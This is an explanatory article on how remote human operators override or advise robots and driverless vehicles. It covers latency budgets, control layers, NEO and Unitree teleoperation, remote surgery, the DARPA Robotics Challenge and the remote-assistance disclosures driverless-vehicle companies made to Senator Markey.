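# Human takeover of robots from a distance: delay, vision, touch and the transfer of control

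## How a remote person overrides a robot

Teleoperation is the control of a machine by a person at a distance, called the operator. People have operated undersea vehicles and planetary rovers this way for decades. Humanoid robots drew attention in the field after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which led the American defence research agency DARPA to launch the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for robots under human supervision. Many newer robots run a policy, a learned controller that turns sensor data into the robot's actions, so the operator may only watch for long stretches. An override is any human command that takes precedence over the policy, from a simple stop to full control. It becomes a takeover when the operator's commands replace or dominate the policy's, and the later return of control to the policy is the hand-back. Whether an operator can step in reliably when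 the policy goes wrong depends on the operator and on the chain of equipment that connects them to the robot.

### The stages of an intervention

Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a frying pan from the stove to the sink. The pan has begun to slip and turn in its fingers, but its policy keeps it walking. An operator in another building is watching through a virtual-reality headset.

The operator sees the slip late, because the robot's camera must first record it, and a camera that takes 30 images a second may need 33 milliseconds (ms) to produce the next one. Software on the robot then converts and compresses the image, which waits in a queue before crossing the uplink (the path from robot to operator) to the headset, where it is decoded and drawn. In *TeleMultiStream*, Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed this path for a system that sends several camera views at once. The median delay from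 the robot's lens to the headset's screen was between 60 and 94 ms on a wired local network, depending on the encoder and on the number and resolution of the views. Compression took only about 9 to 12 ms in the most demanding set-up. Much of the design aims to keep images from waiting, so a new image replaces an older one still in the queue. But most compressed images record only the changes from an earlier one, so when the sender drops an image it must also skip those that depend on it, until it can send a complete picture.

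Next the operator has to notice that something is wrong. The survey *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) puts human reaction time to a signal at about 250 to 300 ms for something seen and 100 to 150 ms for something felt. It takes longer to work out that the pan is slipping and to choose between tightening the grip, putting a second hand under the pan and setting it down on the nearest worktop, and nobody can say in advance how much longer.

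When the operator moves, trackers measure the movement, and the measurement crosses the downlink, from operator to robot, in under 2 ms on Lv and colleagues' wired network. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes the steps that follow before the robot's fingers close. A filter smooths the operator's pose, a retargeting program maps human proportions onto the robot's, inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that would put the hand in the right place, and a second filter smooths those angles. The paper recommends reducing the delays in filtering, in the robot's own motion and in the returning video before trying to shorten computing time. The operator learns whether the grip has held only after new video passes through the camera, encoder, uplink and display.

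In fast recent humanoid systems, the robot moves between 50 and 250 ms after the operator does. Adding the video delay and the operator's simple visual reaction time brings the total to roughly 0.36 to 0.64 seconds. This total combines figures from different laboratories, and it is a minimum because it leaves out the time needed to decide what to do and reach the controls. A dropped pan falls about 65 cm in 0.36 seconds, so the operator has to act while it is still slipping from the robot's fingers. The time budget runs from the first sign of a failure to the last moment at which someone can avert it. Takeover time runs from an alert, or from that first sign, to the operator's first effective command. To avert the failure, the takeover time must fit within the budget and leave enough time for the command to work.

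### The layers of control

A humanoid runs several controllers stacked on top of one another, with the fastest at the bottom. The lowest compares the angle of each joint with a target and sets the motor's torque accordingly, usually by a proportional-derivative (PD) rule:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q the measured angle and q̇ its rate of change. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. In *SENTINEL* (2025), this loop runs 200 times a second (200 Hz) on the Unitree G1, a light humanoid with 29 motorised joints.

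The next layer up is a whole-body controller, which keeps the robot upright and turns a requested movement into joint targets. It runs at 50 Hz in *SENTINEL* and at 100 Hz in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025). In the second system, the controller runs on the robot's own computer and the layer above it runs on an external workstation, so the balance loop does not run over the network.

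The top layer is the policy that picks actions from images and instructions. It is often a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in pictures and words and outputs movements. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 Hz as typical for this layer. *DemoHLM* (2025) uses the same rate, on the ground that handling objects requires observations gathered over time and looking further ahead, whereas the layer below has to stabilise the body quickly. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure reports that its own product has the same order of layers but runs them at rates twenty times higher than in *OpenHLM*. A 200 Hz layer turns perception into joint targets, a 1,000 Hz layer below it handles balance and contact, and a slower layer on top handles scenes and language.

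Large policies take too long to compute for the robot to wait for each action, so they output a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, used chunks of 50 actions at 20 ms each, or one second of movement. In the conventional scheme they used for comparison, the robot carried out 25 of the 50 actions, then paused while the model computed the next chunk from a new observation. Chunking makes the robot less reactive, because its actions are based on an image that is getting older.

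In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this slows a robot's reactions. Let t_infer be the time needed to get a new chunk and t_exec the time spent executing it. If the robot pauses to compute, its reaction time to a sudden event is equally likely to fall anywhere between t_infer and 2 t_infer + t_exec, and averages 1.5 t_infer + 0.5 t_exec. With about 90 ms for computing and network, and 500 ms of execution, as in Black and colleagues' comparison scheme, the average is 0.39 seconds and the worst case 0.68. Computing the next chunk while the current one runs lowers the average by only half of t_infer, here 45 ms. So a chunked policy may respond to a slipping pan no faster than a person, even when it has learned the right response.

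### The four kinds of override

A stop acts at or near the bottom of the control stack. It can cut power to the motors, command the joint controllers to hold their angles, or command the whole-body controller to stand still. The message is small and takes no skill to send. A robot arm bolted to a bench will usually come to rest, but a humanoid may fall because it needs active control to stay up.

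Remote assistance enters at the top. The operator sends advice or permission (a goal, the identity of an object, approval of a plan), and the robot uses its own controllers to carry it out or reject it. Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge often worked this way. Darvish and colleagues describe how operators clicked on camera images to show the robot where to search and set a goal pose for the hand. The robot then looked for an obstacle-free path and displayed it for approval before moving. In the pan example, the operator would tell the robot to put the pan down on the worktop.

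In shared control, operator and policy commands combine at the same time, typically just above the whole-body controller. A common rule in Darvish and colleagues' survey is

u* = (1 − α) u + α r, with α = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where u is the operator's command, r the robot's own proposed motion and u* what the robot is told to do. The weight α stands for confidence in a guess at the operator's goal: d is the distance to the predicted goal, and D is a threshold beyond which that confidence is zero. At a quarter of the threshold distance the robot's proposal counts for three-quarters of the result. This works well when the guess is right. When it is wrong, the rule gives the operator the least authority just as the robot closes in on the wrong target, which is a poor property in an override. The mixing can also run in the opposite direction. In one vehicle that the survey covers, the operator drove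 freely in benign conditions, and an on-board safeguard changed or overruled the commands when it detected a hazard.

In direct teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's motion continuously, and the operator's commands replace the policy's output. In Hu and colleagues' design, either a human teleoperator or a trained model can fill the top layer, and both send the same kind of command to the same whole-body controller. Even when the operator fully takes over such a humanoid, the robot still balances itself. In some experimental systems, the operator instead feels the robot's instability as forces on their own body and has to correct it, an approach Darvish and colleagues call riskier.

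The controls also limit what an operator can do after taking over. Hu and colleagues compared three interfaces. Two tracked only the operator's head and wrists and used simpler commands to steer the legs, so operators could not make the robot press a waste bin's pedal with its foot. They could do this with the third, a motion-capture suit that tracked the whole body. An operator who cannot directly control the robot's feet cannot correct a failure that requires a particular foot movement.

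An operator may use several kinds of override in turn during one intervention. In another of the survey's cases, operators supervised a group of robots in a shopping mall. They mostly supplied occasional missing information and took direct control only rarely, for instance to steer round an obstacle that the robot had not modelled.

### Latency, jitter and bandwidth

One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel in one direction between operator and robot. Round-trip delay is the time from an operator's command until the operator sees or feels its effect. Network engineers use a similar phrase, round-trip time, for a much shorter interval, the time a data packet takes to reach the other end and come back. A short network round-trip time therefore doesn't show that a robot is responsive. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports tests of a remotely operated android in which the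 network round trip averaged about 0.04 seconds, but the picture from the android's eye camera took 0.45 seconds to appear on the operator's screen.

Jitter is the variation in delay from one message to the next. On the android's motion channel, the average round trip measured from the operator's side was 0.041 seconds, but individual round trips ranged from 0.026 to 0.223 seconds. A receiver can hold back early messages so that all of them are delivered equally late, which gives the operator a steady but longer delay.

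End-to-end latency is the time from the operator's movement to the matching movement of the robot. Developers like to publish this figure, but it is the hardest to compare because they start and stop timing at different points. *ExtremControl* (2026), *MIRROR* (2026) and *Teleopit* (2026) all present systems for steering a humanoid with the operator's body movements.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
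|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Scene at the robot's camera | Image in the headset | 60–94 ms |
| *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* | Scene at the robot's camera | Image on the operator's screen | 450 ms |
| *MIRROR* | Software that perceives the operator | Robot receives joint commands | 54.9 ms |
| *MIRROR* | Operator's movement | Robot's movement | about 170 or 250 ms |
| *ExtremControl* | Operator's movement | Robot's movement | 54 or 64 ms |
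| *Teleopit* | Initiating movement | First visible response, for one path only on a display | about 50–150 ms |

The delays given for *MIRROR* and *ExtremControl* are nearly equal, at 54.9 ms and 54 ms, but one system takes at least three times as long as the other when measured from the operator's movement to the robot's. Papers also define their delay terms differently. In *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), "end-to-end" covers the path from camera capture to the policy sending a command, with no operator involved. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes network time in its "inference delay" but leaves out the time needed to obtain the observation.

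The methods used to measure delay add their own uncertainty. The *Teleopit* figures were measured over Wi-Fi by people who marked the first visible response in a video. *ExtremControl* estimates delays of 178 to more than 700 ms for rival systems by comparing human and robot motion in their released clips. This is a sensible way to compare closed systems, but viewers can't tell whether a clip shows a typical run. *MIRROR* uses two of these estimates, 373 and 340 ms, as the benchmark it beats.

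Developers also disagree about where the delay arises. *HuMiT* (2026) stresses how the operator is sensed and says camera-based systems need heavy computation. *ExtremControl* attributes the delay to the joint controllers. The two *MIRROR* measurements support the second explanation, at least for that system. It tracks the operator by camera, but its software takes 54.9 ms to deliver a command, only about a third of the 170 ms delay. Some delay is deliberate. To make the robot walk more smoothly, Hu and colleagues let its whole-body controller see 0.2 seconds of upcoming motion, so the robot has to stay that far behind the operator.

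In networking, bandwidth is a data rate. To push teams towards more autonomous robots, the DARPA Robotics Challenge gave them a continuous two-way link of only 9,600 bits per second and a one-way link of 300 million bits per second that kept cutting out. The slower link could carry commands but not live video. Sending 32 joint angles of 16 bits each, ten times a second, takes 5,120 bits per second before packet headers.

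In control engineering, bandwidth is the speed of change that a controller can follow. Commands sent at 10 Hz cannot describe a back-and-forth motion faster than 5 Hz, however good the network. The joints also lag behind their commands. For slow movements and a critically damped joint, *ExtremControl* derives a tracking delay of about 2(1 − η)/ω_n. Here ω_n is the joint's natural frequency, or how quickly its spring-like control pulls it back, and η is the share of the target's velocity that the controller takes into account, from 0 to 1. A joint with ω_n of 20 radians per second and η of zero trails its target by a tenth of a second. Adding a velocity term cut the delay by about 70 ms in the paper's system, which a higher data rate could not have done.

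### Three views of the operator's role

One view is that a remote person can take direct control of a failing robot if the link is fast, the display and controls are good, and the operator is ready. A second is that the remote person should advise, and the robot should decide whether the advice is safe to follow and how to carry it out. A third is that safety must depend on the robot itself, which has to reach a safe state, one it can hold without causing harm, even if no human command arrives.

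## The view that a remote person can take direct control

People who favour direct control point out that robots can still do little alone. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, observes that nobody has shown a humanoid doing the laundry from start to finish, from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. A person can do all of it, and with a headset and a fast link can use that skill through a robot in another building. Humanoids suit this arrangement because their own controllers keep them upright while the operator makes the judgements and controls the hands. Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, add that the network is no longer the obstacle in most cases. They write that engineers have spent decades "attempting to remove the wire" and should now concentrate on "supporting the person at the end of it".

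Surgeons have also used robots to operate on patients across oceans since 2001, and household tasks seem less demanding by comparison. Proponents infer that a person who can do delicate work through a robot from a distance can also step in when the robot's policy fails.

### NEO and its scheduled operators

The company 1X has applied this idea in NEO, a soft-bodied household humanoid that is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. At its launch, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich promised in *NEO Home Robot* (2025) that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it did not know, so that NEO would learn while the work got done. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes autonomous work as the default and has the Expert "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times".

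Press accounts describe a more hands-on role for the operator. Fortune (2025) reports that the operator carries out the chores. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes an employee taking over the robot from the company's Californian headquarters. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has acknowledged that remote operators will do most of the work at first.

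*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, explains the procedure. The owner schedules the session, then gives the Expert access with a spoken command or through a phone. The Expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers with a virtual-reality headset. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour to show that a person is in control. Owners can also pilot the robot themselves with the mobile app and their own headset.

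SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the robot NEO did not complete a single task on its own when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in 2025. According to SMARTmania, with a person in a headset controlling every movement, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. Those times are tolerable for housework, but the near-fall is more worrying because a person was already controlling the robot when it happened.

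There will be no evidence from customers' homes until the robots are delivered. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for private customers. In November 2026, the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo's *মানবাকৃতির রোবট সহকারী নাকি ঘরের ভেতরের চোখ* still described US shipments in 2026 as a plan, with Europe and Asia to follow in 2027.

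1X regards remote operation as a short-term way to gather the experience NEO needs for full autonomy, BGR reports. It does not present its Experts as the robot's safety system, and its factory announcement assigns "safety-critical functions" to the robot's onboard computer. The company also keeps NEO away from some dangerous work. Cooking is off limits at first, and Børnich rules out heavy, hot and sharp objects in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. NEO is therefore good evidence that a company expects remote people to do useful work through a humanoid, but much weaker evidence that it expects them to catch the robot's mistakes in time.

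### Unitree's full-body system

Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, makes the boldest claim about speed. On 27 November 2026 it posted a video of its Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian system. Operators wear sensor straps on their arms, legs and torso, and gloves that track their fingers. The robots copy their punches and running, and one copies its operator's somersault and lands on its feet, according to UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian, boxed*.

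Unitree claims an end-to-end latency of about 100 ms and a "synchronization rate" of 99.8% in the standard mode, and 80 ms and 99.5% in a dynamic mode. Its post puts the 99.8% next to the 80 ms, although they come from different modes. The company has not disclosed how it calculates these figures. Dir.bg's *Unitree Avatar V3.0 позволява дистанционно управление на роботи в реално време* notes that Unitree has also not explained under what conditions it achieved the 80 ms.

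The claim may be right, since *ExtremControl* reports even shorter delays. But the claimed delay covers only the direction from operator to robot. Adding the video delay and the operator's simple reaction time brings the total to between 0.39 and 0.49 seconds, which is within the range for other fast humanoids.

Unitree called the tests extreme and asked viewers not to repeat them. It also recommends that people stay at least two to three metres from the robots, which would be impossible for someone taking a cup from a household robot. The video is impressive evidence that a humanoid can closely follow a person who has planned the movement in advance, but an operator correcting a failing policy has to respond to a movement the robot generated.

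### The argument that 5G is fast enough

Varga and Haidegger try to explain why remote operation is still rare after six decades of research. They conclude that the operator and the interface now set the limit, and that 5G can meet the needs of most applications under favourable conditions. The usual explanation had been the network. By their figures, 3G links often took more than 300 ms and 4G takes 50 to 150 ms, whereas 5G takes 10 to 50 ms with low jitter.

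They compare four domains in a table and judge 5G capable of serving all of them. For care robotics they consider even 4G sufficient.

| Domain | Delay they require | Video | Force feedback | Uplink data rate | Main bottleneck today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote surgery | Under 200 ms ideal, under 300 ms acceptable | Full HD, stereo | Required, with a loop under 10 ms | 8–50 Mbps | Surgeon's skill, stability of force feedback |
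| Remote driving | Under 100 ms on the uplink, under 20 ms on the downlink | HD and laser scanning, several streams | Not typical | 20–80 Mbps | Operator's situation awareness, tail latency |
| Care robotics | Under 500 ms acceptable | HD | Desirable | 5–20 Mbps | Interface, training, cost |
| Industrial manipulation | Under 50 ms for precision | HD and depth sensing | Required | 10–50 Mbps | Operator's skill, shared control |

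Situation awareness means knowing what is in the scene, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Tail latency means the occasional delays that are much longer than average.

Some of these judgements look too generous by the paper's own numbers. A network that takes 10 to 50 ms cannot reliably deliver a driving command in under 20 ms, and it cannot carry a force-feedback loop of under 10 ms. A surgical system might avoid the second problem by running a separate fast loop at each end, but a steering command has to cross the network. Varga and Haidegger also write that their last column consistently points to human factors, although tail latency is a property of the link. For an override, the delay at the moment of failure matters more than the average, so a link that usually takes 20 ms is little help if it stalls for half a second as the pan slips.

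The camera, encoder and display also add delay. If the 100 ms allowed for driving covers the whole path from camera to screen, a video system like Lv and colleagues', which takes 60 to 94 ms, would leave roughly 6 to 40 ms for the mobile link. Distance adds further delay that no generation of mobile radio can remove. Varga and Haidegger themselves note that internet delays vary widely across the world.

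For a household humanoid, the closest row is care robotics, which allows a delay of 500 ms. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the task. An operator can fetch a glass from a cupboard with half a second of delay, but a glass that slips from the robot's hand falls about 1.2 metres in that time.

Varga and Haidegger also argue that reducing latency below about 40 ms brings no direct perceptual benefit in many tasks, because 40 ms is the lower bound of human visual reaction time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 250 to 300 ms that Darvish and colleagues give. It also matters little for a takeover, where any delay adds to the operator's reaction time. Varga and Haidegger's main point still holds. Cutting 20 ms from a link does very little for an operator who needs two seconds to understand what has gone wrong.

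One review divides the operator's work into five stages: perceiving the scene, understanding it, anticipating what comes next, deciding, and carrying out the decision. More cameras may help the operator perceive the scene but make it harder to understand, because there are too many images to take in. In the studies reviewed, task-relevant overlays and depth cues reduced collisions and raised completion rates with no change to the network. The operator's experience often mattered about as much as the equipment.

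Varga and Haidegger's own case study adds little to this. Five people with varying experience used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for laboratories, to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. The round-trip delay was less than 20 ms. Performance varied strongly with experience, and force feedback generally helped the experienced participants but added to the novices' mental load. These observations are qualitative, and Varga and Haidegger give no quantitative analysis of workload or performance.

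More participants alone would not have shown whether a poor link matters more than a poor operator. Everyone worked over the same nearly perfect link, so the network could not explain differences in their performance. A proper test would compare novices and experts over both good and bad links. The authors also recommend shared control and fail-safe behaviour alongside better training, so even they do not argue for relying on direct control alone.

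### The best demonstrations

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE tested whether people could work through a robot without long practice. At its final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022, judges operated each team's robot after less than an hour of training on the system. They had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks, which included talking to a person beside the robot, flipping a switch, telling a heavy canister from a light one, removing a bolt with a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch. Only four teams completed all ten tasks, and NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, won after its judge finished them in 5 minutes and 50 seconds.

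This is strong evidence that a good interface can make up for a lack of experience. A newcomer could see and feel enough through NimbRo's robot to use a drill quickly. But most finalists failed to complete the course, which shows how much depended on the particular system. The judges also knew when the run would begin and what the tasks were, and no policy had left the robot in an awkward position before they took over. NimbRo's robot moved on wheels, so it could stop without needing to balance.

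Remote surgery has a longer record and higher stakes. On 7 September 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, 6,230 km away. A telephone company supplied duplicate fibre-optic lines, and the total delay was about 155 ms. Surgeons in Canada then came closer to offering remote surgery as a regular service. From Hamilton, Ontario, an expert took part in more than 20 keyhole operations in North Bay, 400 km away, over a commercial network that prioritised the surgical traffic. The delay was about 135 to 140 ms, and the patients had no serious complications during surgery.

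Distances have grown since. In 2024 a surgical team in China used a 5G connection to remove a lung tumour from a patient in Xinjiang, 5,000 km from the surgeon. In July 2025 Mohit Bhandari, in Strasbourg, performed a gastric bypass on a patient in Indore, India, more than 8,500 km away. The operation took 48 minutes and the patient reportedly walked within hours. In 2026 a team at the University of California, San Diego, reported using remotely operated general-purpose humanoids in experimental live surgery. Such robots could cost far less than dedicated surgical robots.

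Accounts of the operation in Indore mention no perceptible lag. There must have been some delay, because light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second and needs at least 85 ms to cover 8,500 km and back. A surgeon who moves steadily and has planned the next step may not notice it. We cannot infer from this how well the same surgeon would respond to a sudden emergency over the same link.

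In remote surgery, an anaesthetist and a backup surgeon stay with the patient in case the link or the robot fails, so the hospital does not rely on the remote surgeon in an emergency. In North Bay, the remote expert supported a local surgeon who was already operating, and the two could exchange roles when they chose. Both knew the patient and followed the procedure together, which made the transfer of control about as easy as it can be. Remote surgery shows that a distant expert can do the main work while someone nearby handles emergencies. A household robot running its own policy would instead need the distant person to handle the emergencies.

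### From a planned session to an unplanned takeover

A planned session avoids most of the difficulties of a takeover. The operator is already wearing the headset, knows the task and has looked around the room. The robot is standing still with empty hands. Someone can check the link beforehand and postpone the session if it is poor. In the frying-pan example, the operator would instead have to take over while the robot was walking and the pan was turning in its fingers, perhaps after an hour in which nothing had needed attention.

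In planned remote work, people can also choose which tasks to attempt. 1X can refuse to let an Expert cook, and a hospital can decide that a patient is unsuitable for remote surgery. An operator who takes over after a policy fails has to start wherever and whenever the failure happens. Success rates from selected tasks may therefore overstate how often an operator could rescue a robot, even if the operator were equally skilled in both cases.

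Under NEO's privacy rules, an Expert can connect only after the owner has scheduled a session and admitted the Expert. This is a sensible protection against strangers looking around the owner's home, but it also means that no Expert can see a failure begin outside a session. An owner who wants help must first notice the problem and ask for it, so a takeover that starts this way will take minutes.

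Some failures can wait minutes for an operator without harm, such as when a robot has stopped in front of a closed door or folded a shirt badly. The evidence from planned sessions applies quite well to these cases, but less well to a slipping pan or a robot that has begun to fall. Even a prepared operator may lose control if the connection drops. SlashGear reports that in December 2025 a Tesla humanoid collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected.

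The closest thing to a real test would be to have an Expert watch NEO attempt a chore under its own policy and step in when it goes wrong, which is one reading of 1X's phrase about remote supervision. The company could then count the failures, record how long the Expert took to give the first effective command, and publish the share of failures that the Expert averted. The Expert should not know in advance when a failure will come, and the trial would have to include long uneventful periods, because watching a robot that usually works is different from expecting trouble every few minutes.

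Keeping such a person available for every robot would be expensive. 1X says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If each robot used one hour of Expert time a week, 250 operators working 40 hours each could serve them all. If an operator watched each robot for four hours a day, the length of one battery charge, they would need 7,000 operators, before allowing for breaks or several robots needing attention at once.

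## The view that a remote person should advise and the robot should decide

In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, which proposed a different way to divide work between a person and a distant machine when signals take a long time to travel between them. A radio signal, for example, takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. A person steering a mechanical hand over such a link has to make a small movement and then wait to see the result. If picking up a rock takes 20 corrections, the waiting alone lasts 52 seconds. Under supervisory control, the person sends a goal, such as which rock to pick up, and a computer beside the hand makes the corrections using its own sensors.

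Supervisory control keeps the fast feedback loops, which measure and correct errors, inside the machine. Only a slow loop, in which a person checks the result and sets the next goal, runs over the long-distance link. A delay then slows the work but does not make the robot's hand overshoot. Companies that run driverless vehicles have also added the condition that the machine may reject what the person tells it.

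### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge almost forced teams to have the operator advise and the robot decide. At its final in Pomona, California, in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks in a mock disaster site, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators could not see the course. Once a robot was indoors, the fast link that carried video worked for about a second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A slow link stayed open at 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a goal for the robot's hand, written as six 16-bit numbers, takes 10 ms to send, and a compressed 50-kilobyte picture takes about 42 seconds.

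So the operators mostly sent goals. Many of them laid a computer model of the valve or drill over the robot's sensor data to tell the robot what the object was and exactly where. They also corrected the footsteps that the software proposed. The robot did the rest itself and kept working through the blackouts.

Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, KAIST from South Korea, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Many other robots fell, some at the door or while getting out of the vehicle. The final showed that people can guide a humanoid through a long course over a very poor link. The teams' robots differed so much that it is harder to tell how much of the success came from the way people guided them.

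Atkeson and colleagues, whose robot neither fell nor needed physical help, concluded in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018) that human operators were responsible for many of the failures and much of the good performance.

### Advice to driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis and trucks now use remote advice every day. The most detailed public accounts are the letters that seven American companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who had asked how their remote staff work.

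Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that remote operators at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. They answer when a truck requests help, for example at an unusual road closure, and the truck follows their suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Aurora also requires that a truck remain safe if nobody answers, in which case it might pull off the freeway.

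The largest operation belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 operators on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is possible because the operators answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. When a car sends a question, any free operator qualified to answer it does so, then moves on to another car. The median one-way latency is about 150 ms from centres in the United States and 250 ms from those abroad.

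Using an operator abroad adds perhaps 0.2 seconds to an exchange, much less than the time the operator spends reading and thinking. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves most questions itself before the answer arrives. A car that keeps moving at 35 mph (56 km/h) covers about 47 metres in three seconds, so it has to check any answer against a scene that may have changed. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

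A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how the car and a remote operator divide the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a student, who had minor injuries. The agency says an operator in Michigan then called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb. No remote operator could have braked in time, and Waymo does not ask its operators to try, but a person was needed to deal with the aftermath.

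Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained operator in the United States can prompt it to creep forward out of the lane. The car moves a short distance at 2 mph (3 km/h) with its wheels at fixed angles. The operator chooses from preset movements and does not steer continuously. In February 2026 Waymo told Markey that this function "has never been used outside of training".

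### Tesla's exception

Tesla's operators can also give advice, change a car's route and move it a short way forwards or backwards. But Tesla told Markey in a letter dated 26 March 2026 that they may take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Before accepting their commands, the software checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition.

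Tesla's reason for remote driving is that advice cannot help a car whose software cannot find a way out. Without remote driving, the car has to wait where it is until someone arrives to move it. Because the car is stopped when the operator takes over, the operator also has time to look around. The task is therefore more like one of NEO's scheduled sessions than like taking over from a robot in the middle of a mistake.

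### The seven companies' answers

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the letters with later correspondence. The latencies below are one-way. Most are averages or typical ranges, and Waymo's are medians.

| Company | What operators may do | Latency | Location and staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh; number not given |
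| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the vehicle's own proposals | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Ann Arbor, Michigan; "relatively small number" |
| Motional | Approve plans or suggest other paths | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Las Vegas; number not given |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Centres in the United States; number not given |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge, reroute; drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto; number not given |
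| Waymo | Advise; prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines; about 70 on duty |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Worst case 333 ms | Several centres in the United States; number not given |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. This is the most damaging of the refusals Markey's office reports, because nobody outside a company can work out how often its operators give wrong advice without knowing how often they give advice at all. Waymo called the raw number a trade secret and immaterial to how well its system performs. Motional disclosed only that the kind of help its vehicles need has changed, with unusual stationary obstacles falling from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now.

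The investigators also found that Waymo alone employs operators overseas. These operators make up about half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. The companies' latencies varied widely, and no federal standard limits them. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for advice.

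It nevertheless treats the extra 100 ms of delay when Waymo's cars are assisted from abroad as a serious risk. That delay would be a serious risk for someone steering a moving car, but it matters much less when a stationary car is waiting several seconds for an answer. Delay matters most for Tesla, whose operators sometimes drive, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

Markey's office also notes that many of these vehicles pull over when they lose contact with an operator, and takes this as evidence that they rely on timely human advice in dangerous situations. Pulling over does show that a car may need a person to continue its journey. It needs one to stay safe only if it can't find a safe place to stop by itself, which may happen on a narrow bridge or in front of an ambulance.

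### A wrong answer in Austin

The companies all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, had already cast doubt on this. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident, partly from video.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its operators the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an operator in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended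 stop arms, and the car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

The car had been right to stop, and the advice led it to break the law. This case shows the main objection to letting a remote person advise, which is that the robot's authority to reject bad advice protects people only if the robot can recognise it. A car can compare a suggested path with its sensor data and refuse to drive into a cyclist, but an answer about what a signal means is much harder to check. The software presumably asked because it could not settle the question itself, so it had little reason to reject the reply.

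Markey's office asked whether the operator held an American licence and whether high latency had left the operator with outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. Novi is in the United States, so the operator was not one of those overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture several seconds old would probably have shown them out too. The operator may have had a poor view of the bus or misread a good one. Waymo assesses its operators on the speed and correctness of their answers, and assessing speed could encourage haste, though the NTSB has not suggested that it did so here.

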